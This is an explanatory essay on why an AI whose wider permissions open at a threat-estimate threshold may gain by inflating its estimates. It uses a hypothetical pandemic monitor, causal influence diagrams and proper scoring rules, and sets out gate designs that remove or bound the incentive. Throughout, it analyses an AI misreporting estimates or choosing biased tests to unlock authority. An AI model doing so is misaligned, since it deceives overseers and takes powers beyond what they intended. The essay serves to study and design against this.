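# Incentives for an AI to inflate the threat estimates that set its own permissions

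## An AI whose permissions depend on its own danger estimates

An AI system that can act in the world usually works under limits on what it may do without a person's approval. Designers can fix those limits or let the system do more when a danger is greater. A *gate* is a rule that sets the AI's permitted actions according to an estimate of some threat. The AI always has its ordinary permissions, and it also has *wider permissions* while the estimate is at or above a certain level.

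An AI that estimates danger may have a reason to inflate its estimates if higher ones give it more permissions. If the AI can plan and its reward depends on what it gets done, it may benefit from the extra permissions whether or not the danger has grown. A smoke detector that unlocks a fire door has no such incentive, because it gains nothing when the door is open. The incentive could lead the AI to report a figure it does not believe, or to come to believe a figure the evidence does not support. Its strength depends on the details of the reward and of the rule that turns estimates into permissions.

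### Why a designer would build a gate

The obvious alternative is a fixed limit. One much-discussed form is the *impact penalty*, which spares designers from listing every forbidden act by subtracting from the AI's reward an amount that grows with how much the AI changes the world. Change is hard to measure, and Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition elusive in *Low-impact agency*, their review of the field. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured it by how an action affected the agent's ability to pursue a set of randomly drawn auxiliary goals. For each action, the agent calculates how well it could pursue each of those goals after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. In small grid worlds, this could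 keep an agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Side effects came back when the weight was small. When the weight exceeded 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. The penalty for success then equaled the full weight, which was more than the reward of 1.

That last result is a small example of the problem with any fixed limit. A penalty strong enough to prevent disasters can also prevent the AI from doing its job. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an asteroid on course for Earth and an AI that could aim a laser to deflect it. Saving the planet is about as large an impact as an action can have, so a low-impact AI does not do it. They also considered gradually reducing the penalty's weight until the AI does something useful, but judged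 this unsafe. Designers might take a million steps through settings at which the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may not be a useful range at all. Their solution to the asteroid case uses two AIs. Each supplies one coordinate for the laser and optimizes only for worlds in which the other is off, where the laser misses and the impact is low. This breaks down if the AIs can observe that they are both running, so it is a poor basis for a system whose job is to observe the world.

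A simpler answer is a gate that keeps the AI's limits tight in ordinary times and relaxes them when the danger is large enough to justify drastic action. Proposals for guardian AIs seem hard to make without something like it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested building a "powerful yet limited" system, the AI Nanny, to keep the planet under control while people work out how to make the arrival of far more advanced AI go well. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the journal version of his proposal, gives the Nanny surveillance powers and mildly superhuman intelligence. Such a guardian would presumably have to stay out of the way most of the time and act forcefully on a few occasions, so a person or a system must decide when forceful action is justified.

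One argument for leaving that judgement to the AI is that it may be the best forecaster available. ForecastBench continually compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the humans, though the human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

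The evidence for disease is thinner but points the same way. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that fourteen forecasting strategies developed with AI predicted COVID-19 hospitalisations better than the ensemble coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in a retrospective test with only three forecast dates. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an autonomous agent platform that produces outbreak forecasts and structured reports; in one case study, the platform used twelve weeks of case counts to forecast the next four. The World Health Organization already runs a service that uses AI to scan thousands of public sources a day for signs of outbreaks, and more than 125 member states use it, according to WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026). These tools forecast outbreaks or flag signs of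 them, and a gate would add the power to act on the forecast.

Impact penalties also rely on an AI's own estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI computes its penalty using its own system for assigning probabilities, and they ask what would happen if it altered that system. One can argue that an AI committed to low impact would make sure it stayed that way, but they did not find this argument fully reassuring.

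### Threat inflation in human institutions

Governments have long had similar arrangements, and political scientists call the exaggeration that can result *threat inflation*. The Cato Institute, an American think tank generally opposed to military intervention, defines it in a chapter on US defence politics as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, which need not involve lying. For example, someone could give a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope a false impression of the avalanche risk by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. According to the chapter, security agencies exaggerate to protect public support and budgets for their missions, and they look for new enemies when the old ones fade. Agencies whose mission is accuracy do it less. The CIA has more reason to get an assessment right than a military service's own intelligence arm does, but it also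 leans towards the services' view, partly to avoid being politically exposed.

Those agencies gain mostly money and standing from a bigger threat. A state of emergency is closer to the AI's case, because declaring the danger itself unlocks the powers. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. It also finds that the return to normal takes longer where the executive can gain substantially more power by declaring one. It is less clear whether the incentive also produces more declarations. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) finds that when declaring is easy, governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853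 declarations as unlawful, but that count doesn't measure exaggeration, because a government can break the rules in response to a real danger.

The analogy with an AI is imperfect. An agency consists of people with careers and budgets to protect, whereas an AI has an incentive to inflate only if its reward rises when the gate opens, and designers have some control over that reward. They can also run experiments that no legislature can. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting companies already wipe their systems' memory, give them a snapshot of past data and rerun an old forecast under different instructions. Designers could use the same method to give an AI identical outbreak data with and without a gate attached, then compare the two estimates. But the AI case is worse in one respect, because human institutions have rivals. In an example from the Cato Institute, if the army exaggerates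 an enemy's strength to win funds for more soldiers, the air force may correct the record for fear of losing its own share. If an AI forecasts better than everyone around it, there may be nobody in a position to correct it.

### The pandemic monitor

Suppose a health authority runs an AI that monitors disease clusters. The AI may issue advisories at any time, but it may close transport links, such as airports and ferry routes, only if it estimates that a cluster has at least a 0.20 probability of becoming a pandemic. A new cluster has appeared, and the AI believes the probability is 0.12, so it can issue advisories but cannot close any transport links.

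The hazard, the evidence, the belief and the report are easy to confuse. The *hazard* is the actual danger, such as how easily the pathogen spreads and how many infected people have already boarded a plane. The *evidence* is the information the AI receives about the hazard, such as case counts, genetic sequences and hospital notes. The *belief* is the probability the AI uses when it plans. If it decides how many advisories to send as though the chance of a pandemic were 0.12, then its belief is 0.12, whatever figure it gives to anyone else. The *report* is the figure it gives. Each step can go wrong separately. Patchy testing can produce misleading evidence, a faulty model can turn good evidence into a bad belief, and an AI can report a number it doesn't use in planning.

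A single outcome will not show which of these has happened. If the AI's beliefs are well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 clusters with evidence like this become pandemics, so a pandemic would not prove that 0.12 was too low, and the lack of one would not prove that a report of 0.20 was too high. Overseers would need a long record of similar clusters to tell 12 in 100 from 20 in 100, and clusters that serious are too rare to supply one quickly.

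Five symbols cover the rest of the set-up.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | belief | the probability of the threat that the AI uses when it plans, assuming the gate stays shut | 0.12 |
| r | report | the probability that the AI states to the gate or to its overseers | for the AI to choose |
| τ | threshold | the estimate at which the gate opens | 0.20 |
| G | gain | what the wider permissions are worth to the AI, in units of its own reward | depends on the reward |
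| λ | accuracy weight | how many units of reward multiply the AI's accuracy score | for the designers to choose |

The definition of p includes the proviso about the gate because closing the links would presumably make a pandemic less likely. The probability of a pandemic therefore depends on whether the links stay open, and a designer would want to act on the probability if they do. That probability is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing assuming another, and the AI's credentials are weaker for forecasts of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it quotes still rank AIs below the best human forecasters. So the 0.12 is probably less reliable than the tournament results suggest, and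 overseers who see a report of 0.20 have to consider honest error as well as inflation.

The gate opens when r ≥ τ. The central question is then when the AI does better with an estimate of 0.20 than with one of 0.12. If its reward includes nothing for accuracy, the answer is whenever G is above zero. If accuracy counts, G has to exceed λ times whatever the inflated figure is expected to cost in accuracy score. (Designers might instead connect the gate directly to p, supposing they could find p inside the system. A false report would then achieve nothing, and the AI would do better only if its belief itself were higher.)

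G can be positive without any malice on the AI's part. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pandemic would do 100 units of harm, and that closing the links would certainly prevent it but lose 20 units of trade. Closure is then worthwhile on average once the chance of a pandemic passes 20/100, which would explain a threshold of 0.20. At 0.12, closure averts an expected 12 units of harm but loses 20 units of trade, so the gate should stay shut. But suppose the AI's reward counts the harm of a pandemic in full and lost trade at only a quarter of its true value. The AI then counts the lost trade as 5 units, so G is 12 − 5 = 7. If the reward matched the designers' own accounting, the AI would gain nothing from the permission at 0.12, and G would be zero. Turner and colleagues built their penalty on the premise that reward functions are easy to misspecify, and leaving out part of a cost is a very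 ordinary way to misspecify one.

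## How a causal diagram reveals the incentive

At a belief of 0.12, the pandemic monitor gains 7 units of reward from an open gate, because its reward counts lost trade at a quarter of the true value. That calculation needed a figure for every harm and cost, which designers seldom have before they build a system. But they usually know how its parts connect: which number opens the gate, what the open gate allows and what the reward counts. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of these connections, and it can sometimes rule out an incentive without any of those figures.

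### Nodes and arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds the diagram from nodes and arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A *decision node* is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node* is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, here its reward, and no arrow leaves it. Every other variable is a *chance node*, which the paper calls a "structure node". A chance node can be random, like the weather, or can follow a fixed rule, like a thermostat.

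An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that one variable directly influences the other. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, and means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use the example of Mr Jones deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, his decision affects the grass, and the greenness of the grass is his utility. Information links run to his decision from the forecast and from the arrival of the morning newspaper. There is no link from the weather to his decision, because he knows only the forecast and not the weather itself.

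The graph contains no numbers. To calculate an expected reward, we need a rule for each chance or utility node that sets its value from a random input and the nodes that point to it. We also need probabilities for the random inputs. A graph with these additions is a *structural causal influence model*, and many such models can share the same graph. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the decision from what the agent knows, and an *optimal* policy has the highest expected total reward.

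### The monitor as a diagram

The main line of the monitor's diagram is:

hazard → evidence → report → gate → effective action → outcome → reward

A few more arrows complete it.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| hazard | chance | nothing in the diagram |
| evidence | chance | hazard |
| report | decision | evidence |
| gate | chance | report |
| attempted action | decision, made later | evidence |
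| effective action | chance | gate, attempted action |
| outcome | chance | hazard, effective action |
| reward | utility | outcome, effective action |

The reward has two arrows because it counts both the harm of a pandemic and the trade lost to a closure. The belief has no node, since it is the probability that an optimal policy would work out from the evidence. This version of the diagram therefore cannot represent a false belief.

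The diagram includes the "effective action" because a decision node has a fixed list of options, so opening the gate cannot add "close the airports" to the list. Instead, the AI can *attempt* a closure at any time, but the attempt takes effect only if the gate is open. Computer permissions often work this way. A user without the right privileges can still type the command, but the system will not carry it out.

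That leaves two decisions, the report and the later attempt, but the criteria in *Agent Incentives* cover graphs with only one. The standard solution is to fix the policy for the later decision in advance, which turns that decision into an ordinary chance node. For the monitor, a natural policy is to attempt a closure whenever doing so would raise its own reward. With a pandemic at 100 units and lost trade at 5, it would attempt one whenever its belief is above 0.05. The choice of policy matters because opening the gate would change nothing if the monitor never attempted a closure.

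In their informal post, Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of this method, that real policies adapt when circumstances change. One could instead treat the report and the attempt as a single plan, but then one cannot tell which of the two choices an incentive belongs to. That distinction is essential for a gated AI, because there is nothing wrong with attempting a closure unless the AI invents the threat estimate that permits it.

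### When an agent gains by influencing a variable

An *instrumental control incentive* exists only when an agent's decision can change a variable and the change affects the agent's reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why it is not enough to ask what an agent would change if it could, using the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but has no move that makes this happen. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes the variables that meet both conditions as those an agent "wants" to influence, but the definition refers only to rewards and applies equally to a system with no desires.

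The definition compares the agent's expected reward with the reward in a slightly altered world. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and let c stand for what it knows when it decides. Now imagine that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d, while the agent's actual decision keeps its usual effects everywhere else. Write X(d) for that value of X, and U[X(d)] for the total reward that results. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context c if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

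E[ U[X(d)] | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ]

where E is the expected value under that policy. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of d implicit, and the version by Carey and colleagues spells it out.

The term U[X(d)] is a *nested counterfactual*. It is the reward the agent would get if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d. This is easier to picture if the agent has two copies of its decision, as Everitt and colleagues suggest in their post. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the reward, there is an incentive on X.

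For the monitor, let X be the gate, and let c be evidence that supports a belief of 0.12. For simplicity, suppose the AI can report only 0.12 or 0.20 and gets no reward for accuracy. If it reports 0.12, the gate stays shut and the expected reward is 0.12 × −100, or −12. If it reports 0.20, the gate opens, the AI closes the links, and the reward is −5, so 0.20 is the optimal report. If the report stays at 0.20 but the gate is held shut, as it would be after a report of 0.12, the expected reward falls to −12. Since −12 and −5 differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the gate, and the difference of 7 is the gain G.

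The graph is enough to identify where such an incentive is possible, without any of these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a route along the arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to a utility node. The "only if" half of the proof is short. If there is no such route, either the decision cannot change X, so X(d) is X, or X cannot change the reward. Either way, the two expected values are equal, whatever the numbers.

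For the other half, they take any graph with such a route and build a model in which the incentive exists. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the route copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X instead has the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the reward falls to 0.

In the monitor's diagram, the gate, the effective action and the outcome all lie on the route from the report to the reward, so the AI can have an incentive to influence each of them. It cannot have an incentive to influence the hazard, because no arrow leads there from the report, even though the AI would do better if the pathogen were milder. The same is true of the evidence, as long as the AI has no say in how it is collected.

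The definition leaves out side effects. A report of 0.20 might lower airline share prices, but if they don't affect the reward, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on them, however reliably they fall. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a broader concept for such cases, the *impact incentive*, which covers variables that every optimal policy shifts away from some baseline, whether or not the shift increases the agent's reward.

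### Why the report should still respond to the evidence

A monitor that gave the same report for every cluster would be useless, so designers want some things to influence the report. A policy responds to a variable X if changing X, with all the random inputs held fixed, would change the decision in at least one case. In symbols, D(x, ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε, where D(ε) is the decision under random inputs ε and D(x, ε) is the decision after someone sets X to x. There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

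Whether this is good depends on the variable. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an AI to respond to its shutdown button, but would worry if a university's grade predictor responded to an applicant's race.

To find where a response incentive is possible, one first deletes the information links that cannot help the agent. A link cannot help if, given the decision and everything else the agent has observed, the variable behind it carries no further information about the reward that the decision can affect. The formal test for this is *d-separation*, a rule for telling from a graph alone which variables can carry information about which others. The link from Mr Jones's newspaper is deleted because the newspaper contains no information about the lawn, while the link from the forecast stays. The graph that remains is the *minimal reduction*. Everitt and colleagues prove that a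 graph allows a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a route along the arrows from X to the decision. This is because some optimal policy ignores all the deleted links, so a variable that reaches the decision only through them need not affect it.

The monitor's evidence passes the test because it carries information about the hazard, and the hazard affects the outcome. The path from hazard to evidence to report remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on both the hazard and the evidence.

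Designers want the report to depend on the hazard, not on what the AI would gain if the gate opened. In the diagram, this means a response incentive on the evidence and no instrumental control incentive on the gate. Getting both requires a path from the report to the reward that rewards accuracy and does not pass through the gate. If designers cut every path from the report to the reward, the AI would have no reason to influence the gate, but it would also have no reason to use the evidence, because every report would earn the same reward.

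Without a reward for accuracy, the response incentive can disappear even though the graph allows it. The monitor loses nothing when the gate is open, because it can always decline to close the links. It could report 0.20 for every cluster, then consult the evidence and attempt a closure only when its belief is above 0.05. That policy is optimal, and it uses the evidence only to decide on closures, so there is no response incentive and overseers learn nothing from the report.

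The incentive changes if an open gate closes the links automatically. At a belief of 0.01, the AI would lose 5 units from closure to avoid an expected loss of 1, so it would do better to keep the gate shut. Its report would then respond to the evidence, but with the wrong cut-off. It would report at least 0.20 whenever its belief was above 0.05, so overseers could not tell a cluster at 0.12 from one at 0.30.

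### Four ways to connect the gate

Causal diagrams are only as good as one's knowledge of what causes what. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that for an AI, many of the arrows follow from how its designers built the system and its objective. The designers can therefore change those arrows.

When the gate uses the AI's own report, as it has so far, the incentive comes from the path from the report through the gate, the effective action and the outcome to the reward. Rewarding accuracy as well would add a second path, from the report through an accuracy score to the reward, but would not remove the first. The AI would then have to trade off the reward from one path against the reward from the other, and the size of the distortion would depend on G and λ.

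The designers could instead have the gate use an estimate from a separate model that sees the same evidence. In the diagram, a path from the evidence through the separate estimate replaces the arrow from the report to the gate. The report can then no longer affect the reward through the gate, so the AI has no incentive to influence the gate with its report, whatever its reward function. The designers would still have to reward accuracy, because otherwise nothing would depend on the report.

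Removing the incentive is easier for a gate than for some other systems. Carey and colleagues discuss a social media algorithm that is rewarded for clicks and may get more of them by changing users' opinions, for example because emotional users are easier to predict. Its designers can do little to stop posts from changing opinions, but they can reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Designers control a gate directly, so they can cut the arrow that leads into it.

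The AI would still have the incentive if the diagram left out an arrow that connects its report to the gate. Such a connection exists if the estimator learned from the AI's past reports or takes the AI's advisories as an input. Carey and colleagues also warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, if the AI were rewarded for the attention its reports attracted, and alarming figures attracted more attention, it could inflate its reports without any incentive to influence the gate.

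A different approach is to let the gate use the report but reward the AI only for accuracy on a question that an open gate cannot affect. The question might be whether the pathogen had already reached a second city on the day of the report. Later testing can establish the answer, and no closure can change it. The reward then depends only on the report and the answer. The report can still open the gate, but no path leads from the gate to the reward, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on the gate. The evidence remains useful because it helps the AI to score well.

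The designers wanted this combination, but the 0.20 threshold applies to pandemics, and spread to a second city is only a proxy for one. If they score the AI on whether a pandemic occurs, closing the links can change the outcome. The route through the gate then returns, even though the AI is rewarded only for accuracy.

Finally, the AI might also choose which evidence to collect. The diagram then has an earlier decision, the choice of test, with an arrow to the evidence. Even if the AI reports honestly, so that the report always equals the belief, there is still a path from the choice of test through the evidence, the report and the gate to the reward. The evidence can now carry an instrumental control incentive, which honest reporting does not remove.

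Suppose 12 of 100 clusters like the present one would become pandemics if the links stayed open. A broad test flags 60 clusters, including all 12, so a flagged cluster has a pandemic probability of 12/60, or 0.20. A narrow test flags 10 clusters, including 6 of the 12, so a flagged cluster has a probability of 0.60 and an unflagged one has a probability of 6/90, or about 0.07.

| | Closures | Pandemics | Loss by the AI's reward | Loss by the designers' accounting |
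|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 60 | 0 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Narrow test | 10 | 6 | 650 | 800 |

The AI picks the broad test because it counts each closure as a loss of only 5 units. The designers count each closure as a loss of 20, so they would pick the narrow test. By their count, the broad test loses 1,200 units, the same as leaving the links open for all 100 clusters. Yet the AI has interpreted its evidence correctly and reported its belief truthfully every time.

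### One graph, many incentives

If a graph has no route from the decision through a variable to the reward, no model with that graph has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. If there is a route, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the numbers in a particular model might cancel it out, as they would for a monitor that never used its permission.

An AI with an instrumental control incentive on the gate may still not inflate its estimate. Suppose its belief is 0.30 and its reward counts lost trade at the true 20 units. It expects to lose 30 units with the gate shut and 20 with it open, so it has the incentive, but an honest report of 0.30 is enough to open the gate. Now suppose the reward overcounts lost trade at 40 units and an open gate closes the links automatically. At the same belief of 0.30, the AI gains 10 units by reporting less than 0.20. It now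 has an incentive to understate the danger, although the arrows between the report and the reward are the same.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold without knowledge of the quantities involved, so they cannot compare the strength of different incentives. They add that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. If the monitor gained access to the separate estimator's training data halfway through its deployment, the designers would need a new diagram. The criteria also describe optimal policies, and a less capable system might never discover that it benefits from inflating its reports.

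A less obvious difficulty is that the incentives a diagram shows depend on what one treats as the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is treated as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on the path from its action to its reward, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. But one could also treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The next state then has no effect on the agent's utility, so the diagram no longer shows the incentive, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

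Carey points out that any harmful influence on the next state could still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. A monitor trained in this way might have learned a high value estimate for reports of 0.20 because such reports had opened the gate and earned reward. A diagram of the part that picks the report with the highest value estimate would show no path through the gate, but the monitor would still inflate its reports.

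## How far an AI will inflate when accuracy is also rewarded

A causal diagram can show that the pandemic monitor gains from an open gate, but not how much the monitor will inflate its estimates to open it. If the designers also reward accuracy, the amount of inflation depends on how the gain G compares with what the monitor loses by making a false report.

That loss is easy to calculate if we assume that the designers always find out whether a pandemic occurred, and that opening the gate doesn't affect whether one occurs. To fit the second assumption, suppose the monitor serves an island country. Closing the country's transport links spares it 100 units of harm but doesn't affect whether a pandemic occurs in the rest of the world. Most of the theory of forecast scoring makes a similar assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*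 (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes an explicit statement of it from 1956 and proves that ordinary scores can fail when a forecast changes the outcome.

### A score that favours honest reports

A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets a forecaster's reward or penalty from its forecast and the outcome. The obvious rule, which penalizes the AI by the distance between its report and the outcome, can reward dishonesty. In this example, a pandemic counts as 1, no pandemic counts as 0, and the AI believes the probability of a pandemic is 0.12. An honest report of 0.12 loses 0.88 if a pandemic occurs and 0.12 if not, for an expected loss of about 0.21. A report of 0 loses 1 if a pandemic occurs and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.12, so the AI does better by reporting no risk.

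A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report its belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse, as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines the terms. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which squares the distance. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the AI loses (r − y)². With a belief of p, its expected loss is

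p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the report equals the belief. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses the same split, in which a forecaster's expected score equals its accuracy, apart from a constant that depends on how uncertain the events are.

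An AI that believes the probability of a threat is 0.12 loses 0.1056 on average if it reports honestly and 0.1120 if it reports 0.20. The difference is only 0.0064, so accuracy needs a large weight in the reward to deter inflation. With an accuracy weight λ of 100, the false report adds 0.64 units to the expected penalty.

### The optimal report

Suppose first that the AI's permissions widen smoothly as its report rises. Each extra percentage point might let it close a few more routes, for example. If permissions are worth v·r to the AI, it picks the report that maximises

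v·r − λ(r − p)²

Raising the report a little gains v per unit and costs 2λ(r − p) per unit. The AI stops where the two are equal, which gives

r = p + v/(2λ)

With v = 4 and λ = 100, the AI adds 0.02 to its belief, so it reports 0.12 as 0.14. Doubling λ halves the exaggeration, but no finite λ removes it. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration is always larger than the penalty.

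A gate with a threshold produces a different pattern. Reports below 0.20 gain nothing, and reports above 0.20 gain no more than 0.20 itself. An AI with a lower belief therefore reports either its belief or exactly 0.20, and it inflates when

λ(τ − p)² < G

Suppose an open gate is worth 1 unit to the AI whatever its belief, and λ is 100. At a belief of 0.12, reporting 0.20 loses the AI 0.64 units of accuracy reward but gains it 1 unit, so it inflates. At a belief of 0.05, reporting 0.20 would lose it 2.25 units, so it reports honestly. The AI breaks even at 0.10, and it reports every belief between 0.10 and 0.20 as 0.20.

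The width of this band is √(G/λ), so designers who want a band of width w need λ = G/w². Halving the width requires quadrupling λ. The last column of the table below uses the designers' accounting (20 units of lost trade against an expected 100p units of harm) and assumes the AI closes the links whenever it can.

| Accuracy weight λ | Beliefs that the AI reports as 0.20 | Designers' largest expected loss per cluster |
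|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 1 |

The closest published model concerns human experts. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that such a forecaster will report honestly only if her score also deducts whatever she gains from the decision. Without an exact deduction, he can still bound how far her report will stray from her true estimate, and for the Brier score the bound is the same √(G/λ). He also explains that mistaken decisions within a narrow band around the threshold do little harm, because the decision-maker is indifferent between the two actions at the threshold itself.

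But with a weight of 10,000, the AI would lose 100 units for an honest error of 0.10 in its forecast, as much as it would lose from a pandemic. Accuracy would outweigh everything else the designers wanted to reward.

Designers can also narrow the band with smaller penalties because, as Boutilier points out, the penalties need to be steep only near the threshold. They could keep the Brier score at a weight of 100 and add a second penalty, under which an AI that reports 0.19 or less loses 161 units if a pandemic follows, and one that reports 0.20 or more loses 39 units if none does. For reports in between, the penalties change gradually from one pair of values to the other. At a belief of 0.12, the AI loses an average of 19.3 units from the added penalty if it reports honestly and about 34.3 if it reports 0.20, a difference of 15 units. At a belief of 0.19, the difference is exactly 1 unit,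 enough to cancel the gain from inflating. The band is again about 0.01 wide, but the largest added penalty is 161 units instead of 10,000.

### Where the gain comes from

So far G has been a number chosen for convenience. In practice, an AI might value the authority for some unrelated purpose. For example, if the monitor also earned reward for inspecting cargo quickly, closing the ports might make that work easier. The monitor would then gain from an open gate even when it was sure there was no danger.

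The AI may also disagree with its designers about when to act if it weighs false alarms and missed disasters differently than they do. The monitor that counts lost trade as 5 units, for example, would act at any probability above 0.05, but the gate stays closed until it reports at least 0.20. Between those probabilities, an open gate is worth 100p − 5 units to the AI. At 0.12 that is 7 units, while the penalty for the false report is 0.64.

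With λ at 100, inflating its estimate gains the AI more than it loses when its belief is above about 0.068, so it inflates and closes the links. Without the gate, it would close them at any belief above 0.05. The gate and the accuracy reward together therefore make very little difference, stopping it only when its belief is between 0.05 and about 0.068.

If the two thresholds agree, the monitor has no incentive to inflate its estimate. A monitor that counts lost trade in full, and has no other use for the authority, gains nothing from the permission when its belief is below 0.20, so even a small reward for accuracy keeps its reports honest. Boutilier finds the same for human experts. An expert who would make the same choice as the decision-maker at every belief needs no payment to keep her from changing that choice.

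Near agreement also narrows the band a great deal. If the AI would act at any belief above 0.19, it gains nothing from an open gate below that figure, so the band is at most 0.01 wide at any λ. If the AI would act at any belief above 0.05, the designers would need a λ of 140,000 on the Brier score to get the same band. Where they can correct the reward, doing so is a far better use of their effort than raising the penalty for inaccuracy.

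But designers may have good reason to make the gate stricter than their own costs imply. Suppose the AI weighs costs and benefits exactly as they do, and they set the threshold at 0.30 because they don't fully trust its estimates. At a belief of 0.25, the AI expects closure to do 5 units of good, and it can open the gate with a false report at a penalty of 0.25 units. The AI and the designers disagree here only because of the safety margin. With λ at 100, the AI would inflate any belief between about 0.21 and 0.30, so most of the margin would disappear.

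The score itself can also create disagreement. A designer who worries mostly about missed pandemics might double the Brier penalty whenever a pandemic occurs. The AI's best report is then 2p/(1 + p), which turns a belief of 0.12 into 0.214. That opens the gate even if the AI has no interest in the permissions behind it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that extra weight on one outcome always distorts a strictly proper score in a predictable direction, and that discounting the future can add such weight by accident. A pandemic might be obvious within months, while it could take years to be sure that a cluster will never cause one. An AI that discounts later penalties would therefore give more weight to a missed pandemic than to a false alarm, and would overstate the risk.

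The formulas also assume that the AI maximises its average reward, regardless of risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the quadratic score is not proper for a risk-averse forecaster. A risk-averse AI that puts the probability of a pandemic at 0.12 would report a higher number, because its penalty is larger if a pandemic occurs and a higher report reduces that penalty.

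### Whether overseers can discount the report

With a smooth gate, overseers who know v and λ can correct for the AI's exaggeration by subtracting v/(2λ) from every report, which recovers its belief. They can even connect the gate to the corrected figure. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how much the AI gains from each extra point, so it has no reason to inflate further. The correction fails only near the top of the scale, where the AI can't inflate by the full v/(2λ).

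There is some evidence that language models exaggerate by a constant amount. In a game from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it higher by a fixed amount. Messages don't directly affect either player's payoff, and the receiver cannot check them. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender, with numbers between 0 and 1. Under ordinary instructions, the models reported the true number plus the fixed amount. When that amount was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the sum. A receiver that had learned from earlier messages could subtract the added amount, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

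In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender would inflate exact figures if the receiver took them at face value, and would inflate them more if the receiver subtracted the usual inflation. Crawford and Sobel prove that when each side does the best it can against the other, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

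To see why intervals work, suppose every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the sender wants the action to be 0.12 too high. The most informative outcome has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer the first message and those with higher numbers prefer the second, so both messages are honest. If the sender wants the action to be only 0.01 too high, up to seven intervals are possible.

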